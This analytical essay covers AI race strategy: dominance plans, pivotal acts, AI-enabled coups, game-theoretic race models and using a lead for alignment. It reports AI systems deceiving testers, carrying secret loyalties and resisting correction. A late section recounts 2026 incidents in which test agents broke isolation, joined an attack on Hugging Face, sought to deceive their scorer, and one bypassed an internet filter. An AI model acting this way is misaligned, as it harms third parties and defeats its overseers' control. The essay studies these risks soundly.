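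Aschenbrenner expects no workable deal if the race is close. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build some more would have changed little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one secret project could shift the balance of power. Even a signed deal would last only as long as inspectors could find a secret project before it caught up, so the leader would have to either stay far ahead or inspect very thoroughly.

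Aschenbrenner supports his plan with the history of nuclear weapons, and calls American leadership backed by military power "the only path that's been shown to work". But the United States failed to impose international control of nuclear weapons while it had a nuclear monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together, opened for signature in 1968, when five countries already had the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. In 1998, when the United States was about as dominant as it has ever been, it couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. The treaty probably slowed the spread of the bomb. That is evidence that two powerful rivals can restrain weaker states together, but Aschenbrenner's plan requires one leader to restrain its main rival.

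### A coalition that grows

Amodei's coalition would secure its chip supply, expand its AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, while sharing the benefits with any country that supported it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which Eisenhower's government shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to accept the same offer.

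This plan needs more consent than Aschenbrenner's, at least at the start. The coalition can't control the supply of chips without the Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies that help make them. It also needs customs officers and investigators to stop chips from leaking out, but it doesn't need inspectors inside China until China accepts the bargain.

Autocracies would also get different terms under the two plans. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in their affairs. Amodei wants countries to support a strategy of promoting democracy, and he hopes that AI can break through censorship and give every dissident an expert adviser that the government can't block. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wants the coalition to contain autocracies and limit their abuse of AI, and he raises the possibility that autocracy should not be accepted as a form of government once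 powerful AI exists. A Chinese government that took Amodei's bargain would be giving up its AI programme to a coalition that hoped the government would fall. It would probably demand far more in return than it would under Aschenbrenner's deal, and it might refuse whatever it was offered.

Anthropic's *2028* proposes less, leaving Chinese companies free to train models but with fewer chips and no access to American models for distillation. The two measures reinforce each other, since a company needs a minimum of computing power to distil effectively. With an American lead of 12 to 24 months, China would not match a 2028 breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects democracies to use that time to write the rules, and expects their influence over Chinese safety practice to grow with their lead.

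Anthropic gives some evidence that Chinese safety practice is weaker. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. These are good reasons to want common rules, but not evidence that a lead would produce them. Chinese developers might adopt American tests to get chips back, or they might build a separate industry and ignore the tests.

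In Anthropic's bad scenario, followers catch up before the rules are in place. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster than America does. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres, with slightly weaker models, to countries that can't afford the best. This would damage Amodei's plan even if America kept a small lead, because the countries he wants to recruit would have another supplier, making a share of the coalition's AI less valuable to them.

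### One act that stops everyone

Yudkowsky thinks the leader would have very little time. Chips are widely available and training methods keep improving, so he expects five more projects to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Building a weak, safe system would not solve the problem, because a less careful developer might build a dangerous one six months later. He therefore thinks the leader must use its AI for a "pivotal act" powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

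His usual example is to "burn all GPUs". He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a rough, slightly high estimate of how much power the leader's AI would need. Since factories could make more GPUs, the AI would also have to disable the factories or keep destroying new chips. A LessWrong writer complains in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people now misuse the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

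The leader can carry out an act of this kind without anyone's consent, but only with enough force to override every government at once. If the act works by destroying chips, the AI must also be able to find any that are hidden. A follower that already has a comparable system may be able to defend its chips, and the leader may start a war without stopping anyone. Yudkowsky argues that any act strong enough to stop all later projects requires a dangerously capable system, because if a weak system could do it, people could already do it themselves.

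In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that one laboratory does not have to shut down the others by force, though he agrees that one of the others will probably build something deadly if the world lets them continue. He expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who can help bring in regulation. He also thinks that planning a forced shutdown does harm long before anyone carries it out. Rivals who hear of the plan will fear for their property and even their safety, and will race harder. The staff of a project that sees the whole world as an adversary may also come to distrust one another.

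Critch accepts that humanity should be able to destroy the hardware of a runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want an AI company to hold that power. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he prefers to reach the same result through many institutions, though he admits this requires solving many coordination problems. His warning about fear and racing is convincing, but his alternative may be too slow for Yudkowsky's deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, came 19 years after the first Soviet bomb. A reader's comment under *Pivotal Act Intentions* describes a trade-off in which a project with less technical power needs more political support.

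### Restricted models in 2026

AI companies already make decisions of this kind on a small scale. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Early users can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get a similar tool. Firefox's developers, who were among the first to benefit, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. OpenAI also restricted who could use its models' strongest cyber capabilities in 2026.

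Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls, so it can refuse to serve a customer without an army or inspectors. It also didn't need the consent of the companies and governments it left out, although the repairs to Firefox benefit anyone who uses it.

The advantage didn't last long. GPT-5.5 had caught up on one of the British tests by May, and Chinese developers were only months behind. Anthropic could decide who repaired their software first, but to control who eventually had the capability, it would have had to stop other developers from training their own models, which no company can lawfully do by force.

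### Who would control the leader

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people may refuse to fire on a crowd or falsify an election. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that persists after the army or civil service adopts them. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup.

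The regimes described above could make such a coup easier. Restricting access to powerful AI keeps it from terrorists and rivals, but it also makes the few people who have access much more powerful. Amodei acknowledges this danger. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He fears that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

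Critics doubt that Amodei's coalition deserves the power he would give it. A writer in Current Affairs objects that he divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing AI to "the world's most lethal military machine". The writer says the president in charge of that military has just invaded one country and is trying to starve another. Amodei could reply that this is why he wants limits on democracies too, but someone has to enforce those limits, and a government that dominates the world would be hard to restrain from outside.

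A leader's bad values could also become permanent. Aschenbrenner points out that no dictatorship has lasted forever, because people eventually rebel or the dictator's own supporters turn on him. Perfectly obedient robot police and reliable lie detectors might prevent both. He says he supports democracy partly because he doesn't know which values are right and wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes. That argument also applies to democratic leaders. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand. But if the strongest countries of 1800 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal. A coalition that can't lose its position has less reason to listen to outsiders who think it is wrong.

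Dividing power among several leaders doesn't solve this by itself. Amodei warns that the world could split into blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government using AI to repress its own people. Citizens of each bloc would still need a way to remove their rulers.

Several proposed checks aim to preserve that ability. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors to search the systems for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to share access to the strongest capabilities, so that none has sole access. Amodei would bar governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, if necessary through a constitutional amendment. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive help oversee autonomous weapons, and that companies promise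 not to stockpile military hardware.

In September 2026 Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that this will restrain the company. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic is acting voluntarily. Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth of that to apply for them. He also objects to letting the current leader shape the rules for everyone else.

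Karpf is right that a check is weak if the company can withdraw it. But his remedy, government enforcement, doesn't help when the government is trying to seize power. That makes Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's idea of shared access more promising, provided the institutions sharing it really are independent of one another. A court or parliament can do little to resist an executive that controls its access to AI.

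Most of these checks would protect the leader's own citizens. A farmer in Kenya could lose access to a useful model, or see his government forbidden to train one, without having a vote. Supporters of a dominant coalition reply that other countries would share the benefits, and would also be worse off under a reckless race or a victorious dictatorship. If they are right about the danger, this may justify stopping a few very dangerous projects, but it is a much weaker reason to decide how other countries should govern themselves. Allies that supply something the leader needs, such as chip-making machines, have some protection, but they would lose it once the leader could make everything itself.

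### A leader whose AI is misaligned

All these regimes assume that the leader's AI does what the leader wants. The AI would break into networks, guide drones, watch data centres and advise the government. If it has goals of its own and can resist correction, its owners don't have the power they think they have, because the AI decides which of their orders to carry out. Their lead over foreign rivals is then no use to them.

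Yudkowsky considers this the most likely result of attempting a pivotal act with today's methods. A system strong enough for the act would also be able to kill everyone, so its designers have to make sure that it never does. In *AGI Ruin* he compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain it. The leader can't rehearse the act a thousand times, and tests on weaker systems may miss faults that appear only in stronger ones, such as behaving well to deceive the testers. He would accept a system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are nowhere near even that.

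Trying to seize power with AI could turn a hidden fault in the AI into a disaster. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to take over a country have to trust it with the takeover. They can't easily use other people to keep it under control, because they are trying to overpower those people. The same applies to a government that uses AI to disarm its rivals. If it succeeds, nobody else will have a system strong enough to resist its AI if that AI disobeys.

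In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China. He is clearly right if the coalition can't control what it builds. But a rival that wins with an equally misaligned system would be no better, so the danger is a reason to solve alignment before anyone takes the decisive step, rather than to let someone else take it.

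Less serious misalignment might leave the leader in charge but badly informed. An AI that monitors data centres could exaggerate its confidence to please its supervisors. The leader might then punish a country that had kept to the rules, or threaten war over a training run that never took place.

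## Why a leader might rush deployment

A leader has good reason to test its AI before relying on it, because a misaligned system could take away the power that being first was supposed to bring. The usual explanation for why it may still rush deployment is that a careful leader fears a less careful rival will finish during the tests. Three formal models give the conditions under which that fear should outweigh the fear of a disaster. They differ on whether the prospect of a worse disaster would make anyone slow down.

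### How the lead sets the safety level

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

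Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the follower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e. If s were any higher, the follower would cut its safety and overtake the leader. The leader therefore sets its safety at the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

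| Lead | Safety at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower could win by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by cutting safety to win.

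In this model, a lead of 1 equals the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution. If adequate testing takes three months, as in the earlier example, one unit is three months. An eight-month lead is then about 2.7 units, so the leader can finish its tests however much its rival hates it. A two-month lead is 0.67 units, which gives a safety level of 0.67 at an enmity of 1 but still allows full safety at an enmity of 0.5. These figures assume that safety grows evenly with the time spent on it. The lead matters relative to the time testing takes, so a technique that halved that time would help as much as doubling the lead.

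Halving enmity would help just as much, and enmity depends partly on what the leader plans to do with its advantage. A government that expects a dominant rival to overthrow it has an enmity close to 1 and will take almost any risk, while one that expects a share of the benefits has less reason to cut corners on safety. Talk of permanent dominance can therefore make the leader less safe even if its lead stays the same.

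### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall chance of disaster before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability decides most races and a team gains little by dropping precautions. The table uses their formulas with µ set to 1, so the largest possible difference in capability equals the gain from dropping all precautions.

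| | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they bring the best two closer together. The average lead is a third of a unit with two teams and a sixth with five. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

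Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know no one's capability, including their own. When all capabilities are public, two teams that are nearly level can see that they are, and both drop almost all their precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 4, the risk is zero with no information, 8% if each team knows only its own capability, and 23% if capabilities are public.

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were in effect ignorant of their own capability, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. This is less true now that benchmark scores and release dates show roughly who is ahead and by how many months.

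Secrecy isn't an obvious remedy, though. The ignorant teams in the model know the true odds, whereas a real government may greatly overestimate how close its rival is. The paper also acknowledges that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity.

### Two countries and two speeds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model of whether a country would want to speed up. Each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Any acceleration reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for the added risk of misuse, loss of control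 or war.

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. When this gain exceeds c, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had accelerated. When c is larger, the countries face a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

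If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2 (all invented values), the gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table shows a country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 24 and when it is above 24.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

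If acceleration causes a shared loss of 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 74 instead of 60, so mutual restraint breaks down. If the loss is 40, it gets only 44, so neither country wants to accelerate first. But once its rival has accelerated, a country does better by accelerating too in both cases, because it will bear the shared loss anyway.

Abraham and colleagues treat the countries as equals, so their model has no leader. Suppose instead that the leader has a 90% chance of being first at the baseline pace and 95% if it accelerates alone. With the same prizes, accelerating gains it only 4, less than the shared loss of 10, so it prefers the baseline pace. But if the follower can raise its own chance from 10% to 25% by accelerating alone, it gains 12, which exceeds the loss. The leader then has to respond. As in the older model, the pressure on a leader with a comfortable lead comes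 from the follower's willingness to take risks.

The RAND team also models the countries choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives. The temptation to accelerate then grows as arrival gets closer, because the ordinary profits of steady development matter less.

### A disaster that both sides would share

The RAND model suggests that a frightening enough disaster could restrain both countries. Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), argues that it would not do so once the race is under way. Tan, a finance researcher, compares the payoff from deploying first with the payoff from letting the rival deploy first. If V is the value of the prize, I the investment, D the loss in a disaster and π the chance that the AI is safe, then in a race where the winner takes everything:

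- Leading is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Following is worth −(1 − π)D.

A disaster would ruin the follower as well, so the disaster term is the same in both lines and cancels out of the comparison, leaving πV − I. Leading is better than following whenever πV exceeds I, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the investment is 10, the disaster loss is 200, and either side's AI has a 60% chance of being safe. Leading is worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and following is worth −80 because the follower bears the same risk of disaster. Both sides would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers leading to following by 50. Raising the disaster loss to 2,000 lowers the values to −750 and −800, which still differ by 50.

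Tan uses "suicide region" to mean the range of prizes for which a leader deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In this example, leading beats following once the prize exceeds about 17, but deployment is profitable for the leader only above 150. A planner who counted both sides' losses would wait until the prize exceeded 283. A worse disaster raises the thresholds of 150 and 283 but not the threshold of 17, so the region widens.

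In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive if its rival doesn't strike either. Waiting is then worth about zero, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The pressure is stronger when each side thinks it is the safer one. Suppose the leader gives itself a 60% chance of a safe outcome but its rival only 50%. Leading is still worth −30, but following is now worth −100, because the rival's system has an even chance of causing a loss of 200. The difference has grown from 50 to 70. Tan calls the extra 20 the saviour premium, which equals the disaster loss times the difference in safety. The premium doesn't cancel out when leading is compared with following, so it grows with the loss. With a loss of 2,000 it would be 200, so the developer that worries most about disaster has the strongest reason to hurry. Even with the original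 loss of 200, the developer would prefer leading if the prize were worth nothing.

Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified joining the race partly by the dangers of leaving it to others. A developer that really is safer reduces the risk by going first, from 50% to 40% in the example. But if two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is rushing because of a mistake.

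### What a lead changes

The disaster cancels out only because the comparison assumes the rival would deploy at once if the leader didn't. A leader with a real lead could instead keep testing until shortly before the rival is ready. Tan assumes safety improves with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose each month of research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. With the same prize, investment and disaster loss, the leader's position changes as follows.

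| Extra months of safety research | Chance of a safe outcome | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −30 |
| 2 | 67% | −8 |
| 3 | 70% | +1 |
| 7 | 80% | +30 |

The size of the lead can determine whether a leader with these beliefs expects to gain by deploying or deploys only because following would be worse. A leader eight months ahead can wait seven months and then deploy with a positive expected payoff. A leader two months ahead can expect a payoff of at most −8, but it would still deploy, accepting a one-in-three chance of disaster, because following is worth −100.

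Tan expects a leader to use its time for safety only if reliable monitoring shows that the rival can't yet deploy. The same monitoring becomes dangerous near the end of the race, because a follower that learns it is about to lose may release an unsafe system first. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that knowing a race is close makes both sides more reckless.

Tan suggests making a developer deposit money before deployment, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. By his formula, the deposit would have to be twice the disaster loss to bring the leader's decision into line with the planner's. In the example, that is 400, or four times the prize, and he admits that nobody could pay it. But in his formula the developer loses the deposit only if a disaster happens, whereas his text says it would lose the deposit for any uncertified deployment. If the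 loss were certain, the deposit could be much smaller. In the example, 160 would match the planner's decision, and anything over 70 would make following look better than leading. Somebody would still have to collect the money, which is easy to imagine if the developer is a company but not if it is a superpower.

### Does the winner take everything?

In all these models, the loser ends up much worse off than the winner. In the RAND example, raising the payoff for coming second from 20 to 80 reduces the gain from accelerating alone to 6, which is less than the shared loss of 10, so the dilemma disappears. In Tan's model, if both sides are equally safe, the leader no longer wants to go first once the follower can expect about 42% of the prize.

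Followers may well get a large share of the benefits. Abraham and colleagues admit that a latecomer might gain so much from the first country's work that coming second is an advantage. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones, and the leading country's companies would want to sell the technology abroad. The strongest case for a winner-takes-all race is that AI could greatly speed up AI research. Such a speed-up also produced nearly all the extreme results in Sytsma's simulations of economic dominance. A leader that doesn't expect it has little reason to accept a large risk to be a few months ahead.

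### Does safety cost time?

The models also assume that a careful developer is a slower one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes this, at least for regulation. It says companies report that well-designed rules streamline their development, and that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. It also credits environmental standards with helping create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.

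Much of the research behind this argument concerns pollution rules, and one review that the paper cites found that they had only small effects on competitiveness. That is a good reason to doubt that ordinary safety rules would make a developer lose the race, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of spending months aligning a new and poorly understood system. Unlike a carmaker measuring exhaust, a developer may not know how to tell whether its system is aligned, in which case it can't know how long the work will take.

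Carelessness can also slow a programme down. Abraham and colleagues mention that an accelerated programme might cause small accidents and a public backlash that stalls it. A system that ignores instructions is also less useful to its owner, so some alignment work is useful immediately. Safety and speed conflict most over faults that would appear only later or in a more capable system, because fixing them brings no immediate commercial benefit.

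Companies do seem to feel the conflict between safety and speed. Tan points out that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AGI safe, in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. Several safety researchers who left AI companies that year complained that release dates were taking priority. But Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in 2026, although a wide release would have brought in more customers. Neither case shows how much time safety work adds, but together they suggest that competitive pressure doesn't determine every decision.

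### Is the rival really about to deploy?

The most important assumption in Tan's model is that someone else will deploy if the leader doesn't. In the example with the saviour premium, the leader's payoff is −30 if it deploys and −100 if the rival deploys instead. If the rival might also hold back, the expected payoff from waiting is −100 times the chance that the rival deploys, so waiting is better whenever the leader puts that chance below 30%. A leader that wrongly assumes its rival will deploy therefore takes an unnecessary 40% chance of disaster.

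The United States may be making this mistake about China. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but a country can pursue that goal by spreading ordinary AI through its factories and hospitals. However, the weak safety practices of some Chinese developers suggest that a Chinese system would be riskier if it did come first. American planners need to estimate the chance that China deploys first separately from the risk if it does, because the chance could be low and the risk high.

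China's leaders could also change their minds. If they came to believe that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, they would have the same reasons to hurry as anyone else. A secret programme would also be hard for outsiders to detect.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a simulated crisis over such a race. A simulated national security adviser led the discussions, and the participants recommended a course of action for the US president. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then they learned that a leading American AI company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct help from the government.

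Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

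The participants thus behaved much as the models predict. But RAND didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the exercise can't show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice. People who already favoured a hard line on China may have found the belief attractive. The participants also had no career or country at stake. An aggressive response didn't necessarily mean deploying an untested system. Participants often proposed more investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. In the newsletter of the RAND programme that runs the exercises, Girven says they are meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict what will happen.

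The participants wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether an AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage. Without that ability, the decision to rush would depend on what officials believed when the crisis began. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats an all-out race driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting advantage as itself a serious danger to American security.

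### Who promotes the race

Some of the people who spread this belief profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could put America behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war".

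Scale AI and the defence contractor Palantir used the same story to argue for more military spending on AI, citing China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would gain if governments and companies acted on his advice.

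Companies have also used the race to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was needed to beat China. The ban never became law. The paper argues that such ideas persist because they suit companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

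Transformer's article and the work by Rendall and colleagues shouldn't count as independent support, because Transformer bases much of its article on research by its author, its editor and others, and Rendall and colleagues appear to cite the same research. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has supported RAND and other institutions that shaped American policy on China. The companies also want different things from the race. Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter export controls, while others use it to argue for fewer rules at home.

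A company that profits from fear of China can still be right that Chinese models are only months behind, and Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. But officials who rely on such companies for technical advice should check any claim that would justify skipping safety work, especially the claim that a rival is about to deploy. If US officials believe that claim without evidence and speed up, Chinese officials will have a real reason to do the same.

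## Using a lead to buy time for alignment

A leader that is well ahead can be careful and still stay ahead, even if its rival is in a hurry. This is one reason Aschenbrenner wants a large lead. He writes in Situational Awareness that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because two sides in a tight race would abandon caution for fear of the other getting superintelligence first. A leader two years ahead could stop for six months after an alarming test result and still be 18 months ahead.

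How much extra time a lead gives for alignment depends on how the leader got it. A leader that gets three months ahead by protecting its secrets or keeping chips from the follower has three extra months. If it got ahead by skipping three months of tests, it has no extra time, because it needs the whole lead to run the tests it skipped.

### What the months can buy

The leader can slow capability growth so that researchers have longer to study each system before a stronger one replaces it. It can move chips and staff from capability research to alignment, test each system for longer, and use its AI systems for alignment research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would use extra time for alignment, testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and "operational excellence", which mostly means making fewer mistakes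 in running a complicated business.

Combining these uses can multiply the amount of alignment research a leader does. Suppose a leader runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, 8,000 on capability and 2,000 on alignment. If it moves half of the capability researchers to alignment, it has 6,000 there, three times as many as before. If capability then grows half as fast, the leader also takes twice as long to reach any given level, so it does six times as much alignment research by that point.

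Doing six times as much research may not produce six times as much progress. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and running more copies of an AI researcher doesn't shorten the wait. People also have to check the work, since a misaligned AI researcher might do alignment research badly on purpose.

### The lead as a time budget

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, roughly the measured gap between American and Chinese models, and halves its pace while the follower continues at full speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month each month, so it lasts 14 months. In that time the leader makes the progress it would have made in seven months at full speed, so slowing down gives it seven extra months for alignment.

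If the leader stops altogether, the follower catches up after seven months, so the leader has again gained seven months. As long as the follower doesn't change its pace, a seven-month lead gives the leader seven extra months, however it spreads them out.

The figures in the table are for a leader that halves its pace. The budget grows if the follower slows down too, as it may if it depends on copying the leader.

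| Follower's pace | Time until it draws level | Extra months the leader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 14 months | 7 |
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 14 |
| 60% | 70 months | 35 |
| Half | Never | No limit |

A leader probably shouldn't use up its whole lead. If it keeps two of its seven months in reserve, in case it has misjudged the gap, it can run at half pace for 10 months against a follower at full speed, or for 20 months against one at three-quarters speed. Theft could still erase the lead overnight, so the leader has to use some of that time to improve security.

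### Who is willing to spend it

A lead improves safety only if whoever holds it is willing to use it for alignment work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sorts possible scenarios by how much political will there is.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | A slowdown of perhaps ten years |
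| B | The US government, which makes a longer American lead a top priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, with little help from government | Much of a lead of two to nine months |
| D | A few dozen people at most inside the leading company | A few per cent of its computing power |

Today's gap of seven months would fit plan C. Under plan D, doubling the lead would hardly help, because the company would spend the extra months on capability or profit. The few people who cared about alignment would have to choose measures that required so few resources that nobody objected.

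Companies' written policies can make their willingness to pause depend on having a lead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes some sense, because a company that stops when it is level with a careless rival loses influence without preventing the rival from building a dangerous system. But the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so they may seldom have a significant lead. Two level companies with the same policy could both continue, each citing the other as the reason.

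OpenAI's condition concerns what its rivals do, not how far behind they are. Under its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must disclose the adjustment publicly. Even so, the least careful developer could lower the standard for a more careful one.

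### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on about 1,200 AI agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also looked for ways to deceive the program that scored their work, and some ran experiments that hurt their own chances to help the group.

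OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. After finding that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

In September, the Press Trust of India reported another incident, in which an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had bypassed a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December the British testers at AISI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption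 seems to have been short.

The companies made each of these pauses because something had gone wrong, not as a planned use of a lead, and they would have had to stop whether they were eight months ahead or level. A leader that doesn't spend months on preventing accidents may lose those months anyway when an accident forces it to stop.

### Amodei's case for pacing

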